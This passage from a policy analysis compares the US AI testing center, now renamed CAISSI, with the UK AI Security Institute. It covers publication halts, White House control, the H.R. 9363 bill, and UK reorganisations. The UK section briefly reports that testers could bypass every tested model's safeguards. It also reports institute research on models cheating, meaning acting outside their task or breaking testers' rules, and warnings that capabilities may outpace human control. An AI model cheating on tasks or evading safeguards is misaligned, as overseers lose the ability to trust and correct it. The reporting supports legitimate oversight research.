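No public answer to any of the three letters is known. The administration may have replied privately, especially to the five senators, who had offered to accept a classified annex. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the reports to August, but Budd had raised the matter in June. The White House therefore had more than four months to explain itself before the AP's November story, and it didn't respond to specific questions about the center then either.

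The executive could largely ignore the letters. Budd belonged to the president's party but wrote alone. The six Democrats were in the minority, so they could not schedule hearings or issue subpoenas for a committee. The complaints also differed, and no official was a main recipient of all three letters. This scattered pressure resembles the free-riding in Gailmard's model, although lack of power is a simpler explanation for the Democrats. Fire-alarm oversight worked reasonably well at raising the problem but did not lead to a correction.

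Congress as a body never objected to the halt. Seven members wrote letters, and only two of them asked about publication. This record does not show that the center defied a clear wish of Congress.

### A new name and a new reporting line

On September 29, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in the government's vocabulary. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's main topic page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), already uses the new term. NIST last modified it on September 30, the day after the signing.

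The Super Intelligence Force followed on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It coordinates federal work on AI and reports directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the leaders Trump named came from Commerce or NIST. Cairncross's spring proposal would have put testing under the intelligence director, but Clayton's new coordinating role didn't give him charge of the center's tests.

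Eight days later, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. CNA's account of the report does not name the three officials or include immediate comment from the White House or Commerce.

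According to the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the center changed directors. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the center, at the commerce secretary's invitation, when he reportedly told it to stop publishing in June. Since the official worked at Commerce, they may also have been trying to show that Lutnick hadn't lost control.

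The Associated Press reported on November 8, citing two former officials, that the center's officials had been informally asked to report to a White House office. This may be the October plan in a looser form, or a separate step. The two accounts differ on how far the change had gone. Three named White House posts would appear in a budget or staff list, but an informal reporting line can exist for months without any document that Congress could request.

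Formally, the center remained part of NIST, and its staff still reported to Raman and, above him, to Lutnick. But after the events of April and June, an employee who received conflicting instructions from Raman and Cairncross would probably have concluded that Cairncross's mattered more.

### Control, rivalry or a real change in risk

The first explanation for these events is that the White House wanted control of the center and could take it easily. The center had no statute of its own and its director had no fixed term, so the White House didn't need agreement from anyone outside the executive branch. The order of events also fits the delegation models, from which one might expect an executive to change disclosure before testing. In June, publication stopped while tests went on.

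But several people with influence over White House AI policy wanted different things, and no public evidence shows that Trump himself ordered the halt. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treating "the president" as a single principal hides most of these disagreements. It may be more accurate to say the center answers to several executive principals, each of whom could use the president's authority when the others weren't paying attention.

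The second explanation is rivalry between Commerce and the White House. Commerce resisted the plan for a testing center under the intelligence director, and the White House official who spoke to The Information complained about coordination. Rivalry would also explain why the administration built a second testing process instead of expanding the first, since the cyber director doesn't control NIST and so has little reason to strengthen it.

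Lutnick's actions don't fit this explanation well. He reportedly invited the two White House officials in, and his standing in AI policy was rising at the time. Axios reported that in June he signed the export controls on Anthropic and led talks on access to advanced models at the G7 summit. The Commerce Department gained power over AI companies in the same month that its testing center lost the freedom to publish. If Lutnick was fighting for his department, he doesn't seem to have made the center his priority.

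The third explanation is that the risk itself had changed. Testers who find that a model can break into hospital networks may help attackers by publishing the details. After Mythos Preview showed what such models could do, an administration of either party might have wanted classified tests and a larger role for the NSA. Two facts support this explanation: the dispute over testing intensified soon after the model's April release, and Section 3 concentrates on the capability that had alarmed officials.

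Danger is a weaker explanation for the breadth of the halt. Officials could have withheld the technical details and let the center publish a summary. The center reportedly stopped releasing even its findings about propaganda in Chinese models, which wouldn't help anyone attack a network, yet it published the assessment of Kimi K3, which dealt with hacking. Officials could have used a real risk to justify secrecy they wanted anyway. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

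The explanations are compatible, and each seems to account for a different part of what happened. Mythos Preview probably explains why senior officials suddenly cared about a small testing office. Rivalry helps explain why they gave the lead to a new group. The center's weak legal position made the halt easy, whatever the motive. If the Post's account is correct, the arguments about hacking aren't needed to explain Burns's removal.

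In delegation theory, this looks most like drift toward one principal, the White House. The same president and commerce secretary served throughout the year, so the changes didn't come from an election, and nothing suggests that the staff chose them. This interpretation depends heavily on anonymous accounts. If the center's own managers proposed the pause to protect sensitive results, the halt would look more like ordinary caution, or even bureaucratic drift if their superiors wanted the reports out.

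### What closeness to the White House could bring

According to the Associated Press, some people think the new reporting line is good for the center because it would bring prominence and perhaps money. The events of June support the argument about prominence. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model before the shutdown, but others made the decision. A finding that reaches Kratsios or Cairncross directly might have more effect than one that goes through NIST and Commerce first.

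The case that a White House connection would bring the center more money is weaker. The center's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, by the news agency's count. Kratsios had already told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, and a White House that relies on it has a reason to ask for them. But Congress votes on the budget, and its incoming Democratic majorities may not want to fund a body whose results they can't see. The connection could then reduce the center's funding, unless the administration offered publication or regular briefings in return.

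This closeness also makes the center's findings harder for others to trust. Critics who spoke to the news agency fear that officials could alter or mute results to please the technology industry. Even if no official ever does so, outsiders can't easily tell whether politics influenced a favorable result. Developers might worry too. Anthropic has been in open conflict with parts of the administration, and its executives may be more reluctant to hand over a model without safeguards if the testers answer to officials who are weighing new restrictions on the company.

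Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. A body can keep its experts under White House direction, but greater influence under a friendly president would put them at greater risk when the next one took office. The new administration might remove staff it regarded as part of the last one, or ignore their past findings.

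It is also somewhat unclear how the center would use its influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, although they can limit those firms' access or drop them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology group Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest developers are also building their own systems of evaluation. The classified process under the NSA makes that question harder to answer. The center could plausibly check the private evaluators' work and publish common methods, but it would need permission to publish.

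### The five indicators in December 2026

The latest public information on most of these points dates from October and November.

1. The commerce secretary could still rewrite the center's tasks alone, and the president could assign overlapping work to others, as he did in June. Two White House officials had reportedly shared in managing the center since the spring. A bill in Congress would write the center into law, which would limit all of them.

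2. Commerce formally chose the director. The post had been without a permanent holder since July, and Raman was acting head. Burns's removal suggests that the White House could block a candidate, and the reported plan to move three senior officials would give it direct authority over people just below the top.

3. Congress set the budget, which remained at $10 million a year. This was the one indicator on which the White House had not visibly gained ground, and the new majorities were about to take over the committees.

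4. Other agencies and the tested developers could receive results. Public release seems to have depended on White House officials, but this rests on anonymous accounts and on the small number of reports after June.

5. The government's testing priorities had moved toward advanced cyber capabilities, with the NSA and other agencies in the lead. The center still tested Chinese models and seems to have kept its work on American ones. Whether its own choice of tests had changed is hard to tell, since the propaganda results could have disappeared from its reports while the tests behind them continued.

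## The bill to write the US center into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the US center its own statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the bill a week earlier. AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

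The committee voted sixteen days after the press reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing. Members offered seven amendments, and judging by the official summaries, none concerned publication.

### Earlier attempts

In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill to authorize the institute under its original name, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense policy bill. A few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected, and the act was not included, Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports.

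Congress did not write the center into law in 2025. In January 2026 Obernolte was still preparing a bill that built on the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force from the previous Congress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that he supported writing the center into law but wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The Senate sponsors tried again in February with a new version, which Sen. Todd Young's office (2026) said reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the center's rebranding.

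In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them, H.R. 9363, covers the center.

### Who gains from each clause

The House Science Committee approved a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with three additions. Most of the text's clauses are ex ante controls.

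The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the center's head within three months. The appointee would need suitable experience, but the bill sets no fixed term, provides no protection from removal, and requires no Senate vote. This clause favors the secretary and, indirectly, the president.

Congress gains most from the bill's list of duties, because a secretary could no longer change it by press release. The center would have to evaluate American and adversary systems, set up a process for voluntary testing agreements and support work on standards. The committee added standards for AI agents, research on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its outputs) and the study of AI systems that do AI research on their own. But the bill sets no minimum amount of testing, so a center that tested one American model a year would arguably comply.

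Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate." This discretion helps whoever controls the director. Any publication would go through NIST's internal review to the extent the director finds practicable, and that review might give NIST's scientists a modest defense against political editing.

The bill would guarantee the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies. It would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science office, so the White House would get findings that the commerce secretary hadn't filtered. It would not authorize the director to send assessments directly to Congress.

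Under the bill, the secretary would send the House Science and Senate Commerce committees an annual report on the center's budget, goals, staffing gaps and consultations with other agencies, and on foreign competition and emerging capabilities. The secretary would write the report and would not have to list the tests the center ran or explain why it withheld a result. The spending committees, which decide how much money the center gets, would not receive the report.

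The bill gives the director no power to make or enforce rules. This benefits developers and existing regulators, though the center already lacks that power.

The bill would exempt information that a company gives the director from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could make it public only with the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it relates to. These protections would clearly benefit developers. The confidentiality clause doesn't forbid a congressional committee from asking for the information, although the department might cite the clause as a reason to resist.

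**Fifteen experts.** The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, at up to the vice president's salary. No principal obviously gains from a limit this low. (The limit applies to appointments "under this subsection," which also covers ordinary staff, so a very literal reader could conclude that the whole center may hire only 15 people. That is surely not the intention.)

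The law would expire five years after enactment. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the current coalition's deal would last until December 2031, almost three years into the next presidential term. The center wouldn't necessarily close when the law expired, but the secretary would regain control of its task list.

### The bill against the events of 2026

| Event in 2026 | Closest clause | Likely effect of the law |
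|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns leaves within days | Secretary appoints a qualified director | None |
| No permanent director after July | Appointment within three months of enactment | None, because the deadline covers only the first director |
| Other agencies take the lead on cyber testing | Director joins White House processes | A voice in the discussion, but no veto |
| Officials stop most publication | Director may publish | The instruction becomes more awkward to give |
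| Commerce restricts two Anthropic models | No regulatory use of company information | A possible limit on the evidence Commerce could use |
| Staff report informally to the White House | Director may send assessments there | None; part of the arrangement becomes official |
| The center becomes CAISSI | The statute fixes a name | The legal name survives |

The publication clause would matter somewhat more than its weak wording suggests. Under it, a director who received the June instruction could have replied that Congress had left the decision to the director. American lawyers disagree about how far a president can dictate a choice that a statute gives to a subordinate, so the White House might have had to argue the point. But the secretary could still appoint a more cooperative director. In the spatial model, the law would make the center a few points harder to redirect, which would protect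 it only from a president who doesn't much care about redirecting it.

The center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models shortly before Commerce restricted access to it. If the bill had been law, Anthropic could have argued that the confidentiality clause barred Commerce from using information from a voluntary test to regulate the company. The bill's text is unclear on whether the clause covers the center's own findings or only what the company handed over. Developers would probably share more under such a rule, but the government might be unable to act on its best evidence of a serious danger.

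The law would most clearly have prevented the renaming, since Trump's order changed terms only where the law allowed. Even that protection is limited. The administration has been calling the Defense Department the Department of War, a change that the House has only now voted to make formal, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. (The drafters of H.R. 9363 had some trouble with names themselves. The bill creates a "Center for AI Security and Innovation," but the entry it adds to the older law's table of contents still has "Standards" in place of "Security.")

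### How the other versions differ

The June 16 draft of the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) included a duty to publish standards and guidelines after consulting developers. The substitute, dated six days later, dropped that duty. The draft also let NIST and the center define which systems count as "covered," whereas the substitute requires them to coordinate with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. The committee's summary describes the substitute's changes as conforming and technical, but the new coordination requirement gives three outside offices a say in which models the center's agreements cover. Both texts left publishing evaluations optional.

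The table compares the substitute with the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft, and with the section on the center in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

| Subject | H.R. 9363 | Discussion draft | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Director appointed by the secretary | Director appointed by the secretary | NIST's director; no separate head |
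| Authorized money | $20 million a year for six years | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | No sum in this section |
| End date | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None in this section |
| Yearly report to Congress | From the secretary | From the center's director | From NIST's director, on an outside consortium's contributions |
| Confidential company information | No publication without consent; no regulatory use | No publication without consent; no regulatory use | Access only for the company and the center |

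The discussion draft would have created a much stronger body. The center would have licensed private auditors to check large developers, referred problems to the attorney general and published summaries of the audits' findings. It could also have charged fees to auditors and large developers and spent the money without a yearly vote by Congress. Those fees would have protected the center from a hostile Congress and from a White House that wanted to underfund it. Under H.R. 9363, Congress would keep its yearly vote on the center's funding as a means of control.

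The Senate bill contains the tightest limit on the executive in any version. Only the company and the center could see material the company had marked confidential. Read strictly, this would shut out White House officials and the specialists from other agencies who now help with the center's tests. Other agencies could still receive aggregated results with identifying details removed. The Senate bill also restores the work on authenticating AI-generated content that Lutnick dropped in 2025, and defines the center's mission as helping others develop voluntary best practices. That mission is closer to what Kratsios asked for than the testing body in the House bill.

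### Ten, twenty or a hundred million dollars

Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That wording doesn't by itself require the department to spend the full amount.

H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million for the center but doesn't provide the money. An authorization is Congress's guidance to the spending committees on a suitable amount, so the bill could pass and the center could stay at $10 million. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought the right figure would be clearer by the time the bill reached the House floor. He withdrew a second amendment, to lift the limit on experts, for a similar reason. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said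 the center might need even more than the amendments proposed, but he didn't want a fight over money to endanger the bill.

NIST does other AI research under a separate section of its own statute, and H.R. 9363 requires the center to avoid duplicating it. Totals above $10 million for AI work at NIST probably include that research, in which case they don't contradict the figure for the center.

### The bill's chances at the end of 2026

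By mid-September, none of the bills from the package had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told a conference, according to Saxena. He hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December, but no vote had been publicly reported by the start of that month. His partnership with Trahan was also under strain. She was rewriting their companion bill on safety rules for developers and might go ahead without him, Lau and colleagues report.

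The annual defense bill offered another route. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, after Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version. The House version includes a program for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department. In November lawmakers were trying to add restrictions on chip exports. Lau and colleagues name four bills the lawmakers were drawing on, and H.R. 9363 is not among them. There was no public sign that the final defense bill would include the center. If H.R. 9363 doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its supporters must start again.

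### What the new majorities can do

In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Even without a veto, most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. The new majorities therefore can't impose a stronger statute on Trump. He might well sign something close to H.R. 9363, which would constrain the executive little and which his science adviser supported in principle. A fixed term for the director or a duty to publish would be harder for him to accept.

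From January, Congress can do more without the president's signature, because committee chairs can schedule hearings and, under committee rules, issue subpoenas. Zoe Lofgren of California announced the day after the election that she would seek the chair of the House Science Committee (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). In October, while still in the minority, she had pressed Lutnick and the energy secretary to answer outstanding requests (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). On November 12 she notified agencies, companies and individuals that they must preserve their records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). If the administration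 complied with a subpoena, the committee could obtain documents about the publication halt, which anonymous accounts have described.

But the center will have to compete for attention. Lofgren's committee oversees nearly all federal research, and she told FedScoop that it has "a lot to cover" because of the administration's science cuts (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about planned investigations, and its late-November entries concern Nvidia, Google and the Department of Homeland Security's use of surveillance technology. Lau and colleagues' summary of the Democratic agenda includes developers' disclosure of safety incidents but doesn't mention the center's missing reports. Lutnick already faces a House Democratic inquiry into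 Nvidia holdings linked to his family, which is a bigger story than a testing office with a $10 million budget.

Democrats also disagree about who should lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on the subject, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. If the panel took over AI, one group of members would be responsible for the center. If the existing committees kept their powers, the panel would add another overseer, and Clinton and colleagues' survey suggests that Congress loses influence as the number of overseers grows.

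Cutting the center's small budget would hardly hurt the White House, so Democrats might do better to attach a reporting requirement to funding that the Commerce Department cares about more. But a spending bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

### The case for a statute, and the case for waiting

Obernolte's main argument for the bill is continuity. At the January hearing he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up a new agency, and he wanted a body with a long-term mission that could supply tests to the regulators of particular industries. A statute would also make it harder to close the center quietly. That might matter more than any single clause of the bill to people deciding whether to leave a well-paid job at a developer to work there.

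Industry groups also support a statute. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements released by Sen. Todd Young's office, the Software & Information Industry Association praised NIST's international influence and complained that the agency lacks resources. The bills protect companies' information and keep testing voluntary, so industry support is better evidence that developers are comfortable with the arrangement than that it would keep the center independent.

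A weak statute could make the center look independent while leaving the secretary free to dismiss its head and the director free to publish nothing. Lawmakers who thought they had fixed the center in 2026 might not return to it until the law was about to expire. The usual objection to putting a technical body into law, that the text goes out of date, seems less serious here because the director could update the definition of covered systems and test any other system considered relevant.

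Congress could strengthen the bill without giving the center any power over companies. For example, it could give the director a fixed term and require a public summary of each evaluation within 90 days, unless the director sent the two committees a written reason for withholding it. Officials could still keep dangerous details secret, but they would have to leave a record of doing so. But such clauses would take power from the president, whose signature the bill needs. Supporters could pass the weaker text now and try to amend it later, or wait for a president who would accept more, leaving the center without a statute in the meantime.

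## The UK AI Security Institute

British ministers created the AI Security Institute in 2023, renamed it in 2025 and moved it to another department in 2026, all without an act of Parliament. The prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, so the government's opponents seldom control the legislature. The prime minister also picks the ministers and decides which departments exist. A minister can set up a team inside a department and choose its tasks, as long as Parliament has approved the department's spending.

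### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modeled the group on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised it similar speed and delegated authority.

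In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the group now called itself, described its work as a mission from the prime minister. It argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since companies would otherwise be assessing their own models. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as a member of the advisory board, so the security agencies could advise the group before the institute existed.

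Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on October 26, 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, he argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that Britain's answer to those risks was "not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023). A week later, on the day the institute opened, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan explained it to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). She also presented a founding paper to Parliament, but members didn't have to approve it.

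The taskforce's research team became the institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department itself kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). This separated testing AI from promoting it, although the same minister remained in charge of both.

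*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute the mission of minimizing surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, do safety research and share information. It would not regulate companies, declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The paper allowed the institute to adjust its activities within its mission, so a later minister could change much of the work without contradicting the text.

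### The authorities above the institute

The technology secretary was the institute's main principal until July 2026. For example, Peter Kyle, who took the post after Labour won the 2024 election, told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, in a letter that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from (Kyle, 2025).

The prime minister could instruct the institute through the technology secretary, and from August 2025 also had a more direct channel. Keir Starmer, then the Labour prime minister, chose the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as his AI adviser. She split her time between the institute and 10 Downing Street and, as adviser, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

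The Treasury controls the institute's funding. In the founding paper, the government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided it showed that it still needed that much. This condition gives the Treasury a reason to question the budget even when ministers support the work.

The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, and the security agencies have less formal power over the institute, but they have knowledge it needs. Without help from people who study chemical weapons for the government, its staff can't easily judge whether a model's advice on such a weapon would work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, both work with the institute. They could probably slow a test by withholding help, but they are closer to partners than to principals because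 neither the founding paper nor Kyle's letter gives them the power to order one.

Parliament has less control over the institute than Congress has over the US center. It approves the institute's money as part of a much larger departmental total, so refusing it would also mean refusing the department's other funding. Committees can question ministers and publish criticism, but ministers don't need their consent to change the institute's tasks.

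### What the renaming changed

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. He described the staff as scientists, not politicians, and stressed that they were not deciding what counted as bias or discrimination (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle promising that the institute's work "won't change." Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

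The founding paper doesn't quite support Kyle, because it lists societal impacts as one of four early priorities for testing and includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination under that heading. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle put bias outside the institute's focus and pointed to other programs in the department that dealt with it. He also ruled out work on freedom of speech, but that was not on the 2023 list of priorities, so the institute probably lost nothing by excluding it.

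The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Sunak had already mentioned both in his 2023 speech, but the institute now had staff assigned to them.

Kyle presented the renaming as his own decision and told Onwurah that it matched what the public expected of such a body. The speech came days after a summit in Paris where Britain and the US both declined to sign the closing statement, so the US government may also have been an intended audience. But Kyle didn't give this as a reason for the change, and he wasn't copying the Americans, who renamed their own institute four months later.

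Kyle's department also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. It announced the renaming together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and research, and hoped to reach similar agreements with other developers. Kyle was therefore seeking investment and agreements from the companies whose products his staff were testing. This fits Aleksovska and Schillemans' point that a single overseer can make conflicting demands, though there is no public evidence that Kyle softened a finding to please a company.

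In the government's announcement, Hogarth, who was still chair, supported the change and said security had been the institute's focus from the start. Few chairs would criticize a decision in their own minister's press release, so his support is weak evidence of what the staff thought.

Critics objected to different parts of the change. AI Now (2025), an American research institute that studies AI's social effects, focused on the partnership with the defense laboratory. It expected the government to turn toward military and security uses of advanced AI, and warned that vulnerabilities in these systems could themselves threaten national security. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, was more concerned about who had made the decision, and rates the UK institute's legitimacy as "strained" because ministers created it without legislation and then excluded bias and wider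 social harms from its remit. Rost accepts that another analyst might reach different ratings.

### What the institute published afterwards

The institute's later publications show whether the tests changed along with the name.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Later published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | A priority | The main focus | Trends report, 2025; comparison of open and closed models, 2026 |
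| Bias and discrimination | Part of a priority | Outside the focus | Absent from the trends report's headline findings |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of two priorities | Not mentioned | A large study in the journal *Science* |
| Safeguards against misuse | A priority | Not mentioned | Trends report, 2025 |
| Loss of human control | A priority | A risk for the future | Trends report, 2025; research on cheating, 2026 |
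| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the priorities | A new team | Unclear |

The institute's December 2025 trends report drew on two years of testing, from before and after the renaming. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

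In its 2026 comparison, the AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The renaming seems to have changed the institute's mandate more than its testing. Dropping bias was probably a real loss, although it is unclear how much work the institute had done on it before 2025. Persuasion remained in scope, perhaps because it matters to security as well as to democracy. The institute's mission statement no longer mentions surprise or humanity. The AI Security Institute's *About us* gives the mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough for a future minister to bring bias back without rewriting the statement.

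This narrowing is a mild case of coalitional drift, since a minister from a different party had slightly different aims from the founders. Nothing suggests that the staff chose the narrowing.

### How free is it to publish?

The British institute kept publishing in the months when the US center had largely stopped. Some of its work was awkward for a government that relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes its research on cheating, in which a model acts outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. The institute suggested that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. According to Mondaq, the combination of rapid progress and cheating contributed to calls for developers to slow down.

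However, no minister is known to have tried to stop any of these publications, so they don't show that the institute could publish against its principals' wishes.

The institute's letter to the prime minister on November 29, 2026 shows how publication can depend on a principal. In it, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

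Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. That afternoon the prime minister's office published it at his request. The letter supported his case for an international agreement on AI, so he had good reason to release it. A prime minister with other plans might have kept it private.

The letter may also show influence in the other direction. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham admitted to the committee that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a place in the cabinet. Four months later he was using the institute's findings to explain why the world needed new rules. Most delegation models treat the principal's preferences as fixed, but an agent that supplies information can change what its principal wants. Burnham had other influences too. He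 had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the week before, a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI tools had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

### From a department to the center of government

On his first day in office, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and with it the post of technology secretary. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend cabinet.

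The new arrangement restored some of the closeness to the prime minister that the original taskforce had. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to bring AI into public services and promote growth. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the new taskforce's chair, the scientist and minister Lord Vallance, reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. In September Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new taskforce. She could bring the institute's warnings into growth policy, but the taskforce's wish for rapid adoption could also pressure the institute.

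Hogarth was less enthusiastic about this change than about the renaming. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports his warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of the department "a big mistake."

The reorganization also weakened Kyle's argument for dropping bias. He had said that other parts of the institute's department were dealing with it, but that department no longer exists. In its fact sheet on the changes, the Cabinet Office assigned online safety and misinformation to the culture department but didn't mention bias in AI systems. Another team may well have inherited the work. If not, two separate decisions will have ended the government's work on a founding priority without any minister openly deciding to abandon it.

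In November, Burnham gave the institute another task without legislation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would publish details of proposed international standards before a meeting of the G20 group of large economies. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The committee could become a collective principal if its members have to agree on instructions to the institute, but a prime minister who chairs it will usually make the final decision.

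### Money and access to models

In October the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, nearly twice its yearly budget by Mint's count. It is unclear how many years the money has to cover. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the annual budget to about £106 million.

10 Downing Street also cites £500 million from the Budget for testing advanced AI, improving cyber defenses and protecting public services. That covers much more than the institute's work, so treating the whole sum as its budget would greatly exaggerate its funding.

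Ministers usually compare the institute's size with that of similar bodies. Kyle called it the largest government team in the world dedicated to understanding AI capabilities and risks, and the Cabinet Office later described it as the best-resourced body of its kind. But having more staff and money does not guarantee the institute access to models.

In August 2026, Narayan claimed that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every leading Western model, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the institute. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release.

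The Trump administration had blocked foreign testers' access to the newest American models, but by October the institute was testing them again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. British ministers agreed among themselves that the institute should test these models, but it could not do so during the block.

### Parliament and the missing law

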